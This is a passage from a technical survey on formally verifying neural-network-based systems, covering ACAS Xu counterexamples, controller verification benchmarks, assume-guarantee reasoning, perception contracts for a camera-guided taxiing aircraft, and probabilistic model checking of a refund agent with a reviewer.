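Bak and Tran also assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors make no errors and that the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. They assumed too that the intruder flies straight and that neither aircraft changes speed. Real intruders manoeuvre and real pilots take time to react, but a safe system should at least work under these ideal conditions.

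### The failures

The search usually found a failure in less than a minute on a cloud server with 128 virtual processors. The four cases below all occur in the original system, without rounding.

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | Length of the run | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 seconds | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get away |
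| 114 | 1,100 | 61 seconds | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the advised turns took it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 seconds | The system continued to advise a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the near-collision |
| 111 | 390 | 159 seconds | The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near-collision |

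The run with the 1,113-foot-per-second intruder shows how little a rule like φ₃ can guarantee. The network advised a turn at the earliest opportunity, and the aircraft still ended up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably require retraining the networks. The case in which the system turned an aircraft back into danger is more worrying, because the aircraft would have been safe without the advice.

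In the 964-foot-per-second case, ten networks ran one after another as the previous advisory and the remaining time changed. A proof about any single network would have covered only part of the encounter.

The slow-intruder case probably has a simpler cause. The system records the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumped from one end of the range to the other, and the advice changed at the same moment. A local robustness proof would not have helped, because the inputs for these two almost identical physical situations differed by nearly 360 degrees, far more than any reasonable ε.

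Random testing finds some of these failures, but not the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, which averaged about 17 near-collisions per batch. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07. The highest aircraft speed at which those 150 million vertical encounters produced a failure was 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

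Developers often judge a collision avoidance system by whether it reduces the number of near-collisions across many simulations. The networks could pass that test and still cause some near-collisions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many others they prevent, which a search for counterexamples can't measure.

### Where the rounded system is safe

Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cells. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, which led them to the case at 964. For an aircraft flying at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185, they proved the rounded system safe in about a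 minute.

These conditions are narrow. A thousand feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof also checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

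The favourable assumptions matter much more for the proof than for the failures. Imperfect sensors and slow pilots offer no protection against a failure that occurs even with perfect sensors and instant compliance, but a proof that relies on those conditions provides little evidence about flights without them.

Rounding has a similar effect. The failures also occur in the unrounded system, so they are real failures of the original networks, but the safety proof covers only the rounded system. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that this kind of analysis verifies a substitute for the real system. Engineers could answer this by rounding in the deployed system too, although its advice might be slightly worse.

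The networks in Bak and Tran's paper came from an early prototype, as its title makes clear. The results do not show that any collision avoidance product in service is unsafe, or that the original table has the same faults.

### The 2026 competition for networks used as controllers

Most tools for verifying control loops work forwards from a set of possible starting states. For each later moment, they compute a set that contains every state the system could have reached. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the tools use sets that are a little too large, and the excess tends to grow at each step.

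*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four such tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the winner of the recent network verification competitions, to control loops. The organizers reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, partly because some remained unsolved.

| Benchmark | Time covered | Best result |
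|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes suddenly | 5 seconds | Proof by all four tools |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 5 or 20 seconds | Proof for all three controllers |
| Simple car steering to a target | 10 seconds | Proof |
| Rotation of a rigid body | 3 seconds | Proof |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 5 seconds | Proof by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 6 seconds | Proof for both controllers |
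| Single pendulum | 1 second | Proof, if the controller acts every 0.05 seconds |
| Double pendulum | 0.4 or 1 second | Proof for one controller, counterexample for the other |
| Airplane | 2 seconds | Counterexample |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 10 seconds | Counterexamples for some climb rates |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 seconds | Proof only for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 seconds | Unsolved |

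For the pole on a cart, CORA reduced the starting range to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach could prove the docking property only after halving the range of starting speeds. The docking controller appears safe in simulations, but the computed sets grow too large to confirm it.

The controllers all have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. However, the way a controller is trained can greatly affect verification time. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, CORA needed about 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and just over 2 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states.

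Two benchmarks show how much the result can depend on assumptions about the rest of the loop. Three tools proved the single pendulum safe with a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. Immrax can only analyse controllers that respond continuously, and the same network violates the specification when run that way.

The vertical collision avoidance benchmark uses a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The pilot can usually choose between several accelerations. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation with the same networks and starting states if the pilot always chooses the worst one. Anyone relying on the proof would need to know how pilots actually respond.

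### Deriving the network's specification from the physics

All the forward proofs above cover at most 40 seconds, but a car's safety shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. Teuber and colleagues avoid the time limit by starting with a proof about the physical system. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a program makes decisions and physical quantities change continuously between decisions.

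The proof concerns a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each situation but not which of them to take. People often write envelopes by hand, though *CESAR* (2023) describes how to generate them automatically. Once someone has proved an envelope safe, any network that always chooses an action the envelope allows is also safe.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates this with a very simple car. Its position p must stay above 0, and its controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds.

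1. The envelope allows any v for which p + Tv > 0.
2. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the car is at p + tv. This point lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so the car is still at a positive position.
3. The same is true at the next decision, so the argument can be repeated forever.
4. If a network f chooses the velocity, the car is therefore safe as long as p + T·f(p) > 0 for every p > 0.

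Like φ₃, the last line is a property of a single evaluation, but it comes with a proof that it is sufficient. This provides the link that Cordeiro and colleagues ask for between a property of the network and a property of the whole program. The proof requires equations that describe the environment. People can write these for cars and aircraft, but there are no such equations for what the refund shop's customers will write next.

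Realistic equations are also harder to handle because most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. A car's stopping distance, for example, depends on the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that replaces such nonlinear constraints with linear approximations, passes these to an ordinary verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

They applied it to networks for vertical collision avoidance, using an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe. The system has a separate network for each previous advisory, and they tested eight of them against intruders in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in about 20 minutes. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the system advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a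 near-collision six seconds later.

The two successful proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a less complete search found failures in both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. Each advisory determines which network runs next, so the system may switch from a safe network to an unsafe one. The whole system would have a guarantee only if every network it can switch to had passed.

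### When the model and the system disagree

Prebet and colleagues applied the same approach to a more realistic car on a highway. They proved that it never hits the car in front or behind in a single lane, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking force vary within stated limits. The network chooses whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. The derived specification explicitly assumes that the surrounding software carries out this choice correctly.

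It was false in the simulator supplied with the problem, where "brake" lowered a target speed and a separate controller then moved the car towards that target. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up. The proof applied to the written description of the system, but the supplied networks had learned to drive in a different system.

Prebet and colleagues changed the simulator's settings so that the network controlled braking directly, then trained a new network. The verifier found many unsafe cases in both this network and an improved version. These were failures of the networks themselves, which the researchers could not have established while "brake" meant two different things.

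Rounding creates another mismatch, as it does for proofs about single networks. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) accounts for small errors in sensing, computation and actuation within the safety proof. It models control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the errors. A controller that wins this game is safe for every error within the stated limits.

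The approach also works outside transport. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Let c be the concentration before a dose, D the dose, and K the greatest rise in concentration that one unit of the drug causes in a particular patient. The network must satisfy

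c + K·D ≤ C_safe,

where C_safe is the highest safe concentration. If each dose comes late enough for the effect of the previous one to have peaked, the drug already in the blood can only decline. The total therefore never exceeds the left-hand side, and the argument repeats for any number of doses.

Sirman and colleagues checked this argument in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, and used the network verifier Marabou to show that their network satisfies the inequality. But Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. The proof also treats the body as a single, evenly mixed volume, and K is correct only if the doctors know how quickly the patient absorbs and clears the drug.

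Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The theorem rules out overdoses, but a network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would satisfy it too.

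## Assume-guarantee proofs for systems that contain a network

A control envelope turns the physics of a car into a requirement for the network that drives it. Assume-guarantee reasoning does something similar for any system whose parts engineers can describe separately. The method is older than deep learning, and *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. It was meant to help with model checking, an automatic search through all the states a system can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so checking one component at a time is often more practical.

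### The basic rule

The method uses a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which consists of an assumption A, a component M and a property P. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For two components running together, written M₁ ‖ M₂, the basic rule is:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ ensures P in any system that satisfies A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ ensures A, whatever surrounds it.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩: the two together ensure P.

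Suppose the refund shop adds a conventional program that blocks payment for any purchase with a refund already on record. Let P be the property that the shop never refunds a purchase twice, and let A be the assumption that the records contain every earlier refund. In the earlier case of the telephone refund, the first premise is true and the second is false. If the records are complete but the program doesn't check them, only the second premise is true. The shop can refund a purchase twice in either case.

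*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) contains a short proof that the rule is sound. Suppose a run of the combined system violates P. M₂'s part in that run is one of its possible behaviors, so by the second premise it is consistent with A. M₁ therefore violates P in an environment that satisfies A, which contradicts the first premise. The rule is also complete, because whenever the combined system satisfies P, some A satisfies both premises. M₂ itself is always such an A, but using it saves no effort, so the method is useful only if someone can find an assumption much simpler than M₂.

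### When each component assumes the other's promise

In the basic rule, M₁ relies on M₂ but not the other way round. Real components often rely on each other, but letting each proof assume the other component's guarantee can lead to a false conclusion. Maier gives a minimal example in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, with two components that may do anything and one property that both are supposed to guarantee.

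In the shop, the property could be that no wrong payment goes out. If either the reviewer or the proposing model prevents all wrong payments, the property holds whatever the other does. This is true even when neither component checks anything, but the shop will then still make wrong payments.

The mistake is harder to notice in a real design. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, describes a simplified version of a chip in which one module requests data and another responds. The requester guarantees that it will eventually accept every write response. The responder guarantees that after sending the first half of a read response, it will eventually send the second half. Each module keeps its responses in a queue with room for two and handles them in order.

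The responder sends the first half of a read response and then a write response, which fills the requester's queue. Next in the responder's own queue is another write response, followed by the second half of the read response. The requester cannot accept the write response until it receives the second half of the read response, and the responder cannot send that half until the requester accepts the write response, so the two modules deadlock. A model checker proved each module's guarantee while assuming the other's, but both guarantees failed when it checked the modules together.

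Circular reasoning becomes sound if each promise depends only on what happened earlier. Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses a rule with two promises, g₁ and g₂:

1. If g₂ has held for the first k − 1 steps, M₁ ensures that g₁ holds through step k.
2. If g₁ has held for the first k − 1 steps, M₂ ensures that g₂ holds through step k.
3. Together, g₁ and g₂ imply P.

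If either promise ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. Both promises would have held at every earlier step, so by the first two premises both would hold at this step too, a contradiction. The careless proof about the shop no longer works, because a proposing model that checks nothing can violate its promise at the very first step.

This argument needs a first step at which something goes wrong. A violation of "never pay twice" has one, the second payment, but a violation of "eventually respond" doesn't, because the response could always come later. Agarwal and colleagues therefore replaced the chip's promises with deadlines. They gave the requester 8 clock cycles to accept a write response and varied the responder's deadline. The responder's proof failed at 9 cycles or fewer, the requester's proof failed at 12 or more, and both failed at 10 or 11. They found no pair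 of deadlines for which both proofs passed. For promises without deadlines, they recommend a stricter rule by Kenneth McMillan, which lets a proof use another promise about the same moment only if a fixed, non-circular order permits it. Every way of applying that rule to the chip included a check that failed.

A sound argument can also fail because of how the model checker handles assumptions. In another of their examples, one module sends packets to a second, which has room for eight and uses a counter to record how many are waiting. A bug lets the second module report removing a packet when none is there, so the counter drops below zero and wraps round to 15. This violates the assumption that the first module never sends too many packets. Some model checkers discard any run that cannot continue without violating an assumption, so they discard the run with the bug and report that the second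 module is correct.

Maier proves that a circular rule for combining a given set of promises cannot be both sound and complete if each of its conditions involves only one component. Abd Elkader's rule is complete because its user can choose new promises to suit the proof. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that proofs using some circular rules, including a complete one, can be converted efficiently into non-circular proofs and back. Circularity is therefore mainly a convenience, but it can be valuable. In all of Abd Elkader's tests, the circular rule needed smaller assumptions than an established non-circular method.

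### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the basic rule to an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from each image the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

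The researchers put the controller and the aircraft's dynamics in M₁ because they could model both with a finite number of states. M₂ contains the camera and the network. M₁ gives M₂ the aircraft's actual position, which affects the image, and M₂ returns the network's estimate, which the controller uses. To keep the model finite, the researchers divided the angle into 3 ranges and the distance into 3 to 101 ranges.

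They first confirmed that M₁ is safe if every estimate is correct. Then they allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest assumption, which is the A such that, for any M₂, M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P exactly when M₂ satisfies A. A stronger assumption would exclude some networks that keep the aircraft safe, and a weaker one would allow some that do not.

The algorithm has five steps:

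1. Combine M₁ with an error state that represents any violation of P, and hide everything except the actual positions and the estimates.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If M₁ can reach the error state through hidden steps or changes in the actual position, mark the earlier state as an error too. The network cannot prevent those steps, so the last thing it could have done differently is the estimate before them.
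3. Make the result deterministic by merging states that the same visible sequence can lead to. If any of the merged states is an error, the merged state is an error.
4. Complete the result by adding a transition for every sequence M₁ never produces. These lead to a harmless extra state, since there is no reason to forbid them.
5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the ones the assumption allows.

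Păsăreanu and colleagues reported sizes for a version of the assumption that mentions only the estimates:

| Distance ranges | Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in the assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption grows in proportion to the number of possible estimates, while M₁ grows much faster. A person could read and understand the smallest assumption.

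The researchers derived requirements for single images from the fuller version, which also mentions actual positions. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and is pointing between 11.66 and 35 degrees further right, the controller must turn left. With the coarsest division, three of the nine possible estimates make it turn left, and the network may return any of the three, even though two are wrong. A camera and network that met every such requirement would satisfy the weakest assumption.

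### The premise that nobody could prove

To finish the proof, someone would have to show that the camera and the network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise mathematical model of the camera and everything it might photograph.

A faster network verifier would solve only the first of these problems. To check the requirement for an aircraft pointing right, the verifier would need the set of all images the camera could take from those positions, including images with wet tarmac, low sun and worn paint. Unlike the set of images within ε of one photograph, this set has no known description as constraints on pixels.

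In their 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues hoped to build the network's contract from robustness proofs. They grouped inputs with known labels into clusters and tried to prove that the network gives the same label throughout the region around each cluster. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, they proved 125 regions safe against every wrong label and another 52 safe against particular wrong labels. For inputs outside the regions, they planned runtime guards that would trigger a fail-safe action. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the earlier one left open how to relate such contracts precisely to a property of the whole system. The newer method solves that problem by constraining the network's outputs instead of its inputs, although the outputs still depend on images that nobody can fully describe.

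### Monitoring the assumption instead

Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking the assumption while the system runs, since nobody could prove that the network satisfies it. The assumption is a small state machine, so a runtime monitor (a program that watches for violations of a stated rule) can enforce it by updating the state machine after each estimate and stopping the system at the first estimate the assumption forbids.

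The full weakest assumption mentions the aircraft's actual position, which the system does not know, so the monitor uses the version based only on estimates. The researchers prove that leaving out this information can only reduce the set of allowed sequences. The same estimates may be compatible with several actual situations, and the monitor must reject an estimate if it would lead to a violation in any of them.

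Sometimes this leaves the monitor with nothing it can allow. A monitor that has only the shop agent's own records cannot distinguish a customer who received a refund by telephone from one who did not, so it would have to block every refund to rule out double refunds.

The lack of position information does not seem to matter in the taxiing model, because the modelled aircraft always starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and each command has exactly one result. The commands alone therefore determine where it is. With the coarsest division, the monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of distance and angle that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. The monitor's guarantee thus relies on a model of movement in which the aircraft would not need a camera. A real aircraft needs one partly because wind and uneven ground make it drift.

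When the monitor detects a forbidden estimate, the model enters an abort state and stays there. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to confirm that the monitored system never violates either safety limit. This result holds partly because nothing happens in the model after an abort. For a real aircraft, someone would also have to show that braking, or handing control to a pilot, is safe from every position where the monitor might intervene. This is plausible for taxiing, since the aircraft can usually stop, but an aircraft about to land has fewer safe options. Interventions would come up in practice, because the probability of an abort approaches 1 on long enough runs for both versions of the network they tested.

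### Contracts based on measured perception

A weakest assumption ignores how the network actually performs. A perception contract takes this into account. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set of estimates M(x) for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the estimate produced by the perception software belongs to M(x).
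- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if the estimate can be any member of M(x).

Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. Li and colleagues fit the sets to sampled data, then compute which states the system could reach. If they can't prove correctness, they divide the starting states into smaller groups and remove environments in which perception works badly. The result includes the conditions under which the system is safe, provided the perception software conforms.

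The case studies for this method were an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Both used the real perception code, but the flights were simulated.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Sampled estimates that conformed | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Test flights in the accepted conditions | All 30 safe | All 20 safe |
| Test flights in the rejected conditions | 8 of 10 unsafe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

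The landing analysis rejected one set of conditions in which the general light level was close to normal, because sun glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the markings. An engineer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could easily have missed this.

The safety theorem requires every estimate to conform to the contract, but roughly 410 of the approximately 30,000 estimates in the 30 safe landings did not, an average of about 14 per landing. The theorem therefore can't explain all of those safe landings. Li and colleagues also warn that the measured conformance applies only if the system later encounters the same mix of conditions as in the samples.

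A running system doesn't know its true state, so it cannot check conformance directly. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the contract by learning how wrong each estimate might be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply a similar idea to driving. Their software finds a set of states that could have produced an estimate and controls the car as if it were in the riskiest of them. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

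The tests covered 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54, but with real vision networks it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. It increased driving time by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception, so it did not keep the car safe simply by stopping it. In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state sometimes fell outside the computed set, according to the logs.

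### Contracts between several agents

The systems discussed so far have one controller and a fixed criterion for success. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) develops contracts for systems with several agents, where only partial success may be possible. Its logic scores each run from 0 to 1 on each requirement, and a system is correct if it always achieves the best total score its circumstances allow.

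In one example, two vehicles deliver goods to a building site and a third provides video. The shared task of answering calls from the site counts for half the total score, and each vehicle's own requirements count for a sixth. If the weather is always bad and calls never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The delivery vehicles can reach it if both travel in bad weather and score ½ each on their own requirements, or if one does all the work and scores 0 while the other scores 1. The contract specifies which of these divisions is acceptable and what each vehicle may assume about the others.

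Each vehicle's assumptions follow from the other vehicles' guarantees, so the reasoning is circular. To keep it sound, Dewes and Dimitrova require that any failure of the shared task happen at a definite moment, which rules out tasks like "eventually respond". They prove that agents satisfying the contract also satisfy the overall requirement, and that every correct system satisfies some contract.

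They compared this method with checking the whole system at once, with a limit of 30 minutes:

| System | Agents | Using contracts (seconds) | Whole system (seconds) | Recheck after changing one agent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 | Timed out | 24 |
| Shared tasks | 4 | 50 | 34 | 4 |
| Shared tasks, larger | 6 | 156 | 289 | 13 |
| Robots helping each other | 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
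| Robots helping each other, larger | 5 | 15.7 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| Synchronized response | 3 | 439 | Timed out | 10 |

Contracts were slower on three of the smaller problems but made the two hardest feasible. The last column may matter more to engineers, who often replace one component of a working system. These agents are finite-state machines that the verifier can inspect completely, so contracts for agents built on language models need a different approach.

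### Whether the method only moves the problem

The best argument for assume-guarantee reasoning is that it turns a requirement for a whole system into one for a network. A tester can check a single image against "if the aircraft is here and pointing this way, return one of these three estimates", but not against "stay on the taxiway". Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these network requirements to help specify what the network should do. The requirements also permit harmless errors, so developers could concentrate on the dangerous ones. The analysis of M₁ doesn't involve the network, so it remains valid when the network is retrained.

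The obvious objection is that the analysis leaves the hard part unproved, namely whether TaxiNet is accurate enough. It proves only that the aircraft is safe if the camera and network satisfy an assumption, and most of the risk is that they don't satisfy it.

One reply is that a monitor can enforce the assumption. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) supports the general idea, since it argues that checks made before deployment are often not enough for learned perception. But a monitor replaces one unproved premise with two others: that the model of the aircraft's movement is accurate, and that stopping is safe. This is often worthwhile because engineers know much more about brakes and tyres than about every image a camera might take. A monitor is less useful for the refund shop, where the missing fact is in another database. The best solution there is to give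 the agent access to the telephone records, which makes the assumption true.

Another reply is that testers can measure how often the network meets its requirement. This is probably the most practical use of the method, and the driving experiment suggests that conformance is the right thing to measure, since Miao and colleagues traced the remaining failures to violations of the contract. However, the basic rule applies only if the second premise is true without exception. It gives no way to turn 92.4% conformance into a probability that the aircraft lands safely, particularly if errors tend to occur together.

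## Probabilistic model checking with measured error rates

An assume-guarantee proof no longer applies once a component violates its guarantee, as perception networks and language models regularly do. Probabilistic model checking accounts for these failures by using their rates. An engineer describes the system as a set of states, with a probability for each step from one state to another. A tool then computes the probability that a run reaches a state the engineer wants to avoid. The computation is rarely in doubt, but it is harder to justify the source of the probabilities and to show that each state records enough about what has already happened.

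### Markov chains, choices and PCTL

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′. The probabilities of the moves out of any state add up to 1. Every calculation below relies on the Markov property, which means that the probability of each move depends only on the current state and not on how the system reached it.

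A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that each state offers one or more actions, each with its own set of probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain. Choices are useful when nobody knows how likely a decision is, because a model checker can compute the highest and lowest probability of failure over all policies.

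Engineers usually state the property in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. The formula P≤0.02 [F wrong] means the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "wrong" is at most 2%. F stands for "eventually" and G for "always". Writing P=? in place of the bound makes the tool compute the probability. Dantas and colleagues suggest restating familiar rules this way, so that "authenticate before reading the data" becomes a requirement that the probability of reading the data without authentication is below 0.01.

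To find the probability of reaching a target, the tool gives each state s an unknown x(s), the probability of reaching the target from there:

1. If s is a target state, x(s) = 1.
2. If no path from s leads to the target, x(s) = 0.
3. Otherwise, x(s) is the sum of P(s, s′)·x(s′) over all possible next states s′.

This gives one linear equation for each remaining state, and the equations have a single solution. For a decision process, the third rule takes the largest or smallest sum over the available actions. Tools often solve large models by repeated approximation, so the precision setting can change the answer. In a children's board game that Volk and colleagues use as an example, the best possible chance of winning is about 63%, but Storm returned 58% when they loosened the precision from one millionth to 0.1.

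### The refund agent as a Markov chain

Suppose testers have measured two error rates for the shop's agent. The proposing model gets 10% of its proposals wrong. The reviewing call approves 10% of the wrong proposals and all of the correct ones. After a rejection, the proposing model tries again.

| State | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Correct proposal | 0.9 |
| Proposing | Wrong proposal | 0.1 |
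| Correct proposal | Correct payment | 1 |
| Wrong proposal | Wrong payment | 0.1 |
| Wrong proposal | Proposing | 0.9 |

Let p be the probability that a request ends in a wrong payment. The first proposal is wrong and gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It is wrong and gets rejected with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which returns the agent to the start, where the probability of a wrong payment is again p. Therefore

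p = 0.01 + 0.09p,

which gives p = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. Without the reviewer it would be 10%. Even so, if requests are independent, the shop has a 67% chance of making at least one wrong payment in every 100 refunds. An owner who wants no wrong payments would need much lower error rates.

The same method works with letters in place of numbers. If the proposing model is wrong with probability w, and the reviewer approves a share m of wrong proposals and rejects a share r of correct ones, then

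p = wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − r)).

Under this formula, if the reviewer starts rejecting half of the correct proposals while still missing 10% of the wrong ones, the risk of a wrong payment doubles to 2.2%. The risk rises because each unnecessary rejection gives the proposing model another chance to make a mistake that the reviewer will miss.

The shop could also let the agent hand a request to staff after a rejection. If nobody knows when the agent will do so, the model becomes a decision process. Assuming the staff make no mistakes, the probability of a wrong payment is 1.0% if the agent always hands over after the first rejection and 1.1% if it never does. On these figures, handing over hardly seems worth the staff's time.

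The calculation assumes that both error rates stay fixed, but customers may change what they ask for and the shop may replace a model. It also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts and has the same 10% chance of error. This is doubtful if the model reads the same request and the same incomplete records again. Finally, the testers must have measured the reviewer's miss rate on wrong proposals written by this proposing model. A reviewer that catches 90% of the obvious errors in a test set may catch fewer of the mistakes made by a model closely related to it, and experiments on combined agents have measured this kind of dependence.

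### A taxiing aircraft with measured perception errors

The method has been applied to a real network in TaxiNet, a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The weakest assumption specified which of the network's estimates were acceptable, but not how often the network would produce them. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured probabilities.

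They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from their industrial partner and counted how often it gave each estimate for each true position. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. These are the counts for the aircraft's heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
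| Left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

They made a similar table for the distance from the centre line, which they divided into five ranges. Each state of the Markov chain contains the true distance and heading, the network's latest estimates, the controller's command and a step counter. At each step, the model draws estimates from the tables, the controller chooses a command, and a simple model of the aircraft's movement gives the next position. The two properties are P=? [F cte = −1] and P=? [F he = −1], where cte = −1 means the aircraft has left the taxiway and he = −1 means it has turned more than 35 degrees.

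The researchers also tested a run-time guard. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they searched for patterns of neuron values that occurred when the network was wrong by more than a metre or five degrees. One pattern matched 755 images, and the network was wrong on every one. The guard rejects any image that matches a selected pattern and takes a new image, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed, and the researchers computed new confusion matrices from those.

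They published both models in full. Solving them for the first three control steps, with the aircraft starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, gives the failure probabilities in this table:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance range estimated correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading estimated correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
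| Aircraft turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A modest gain in accuracy roughly halves both risks because of which errors the guard removes. Nearly all the danger in this model comes from the right-hand side. There, the network recognizes only about half of the headings and sometimes mistakes right for left, which can make the controller turn the aircraft further right. The guard reduces this mistake from 10.7% to 4.8%, an improvement that overall accuracy would not have revealed.

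The probabilities also depend on how long the aircraft taxis. An error is possible from every position in the model, so without a time limit the probability of failure would rise to 1.

Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a local robustness check could also serve as a guard if it is fast enough. This would be a good use for a certificate on a single input. The check would only have to pass more often when the network's answer is right than when it is wrong, without proving the answer right. A confusion matrix can show whether the check meets this requirement.

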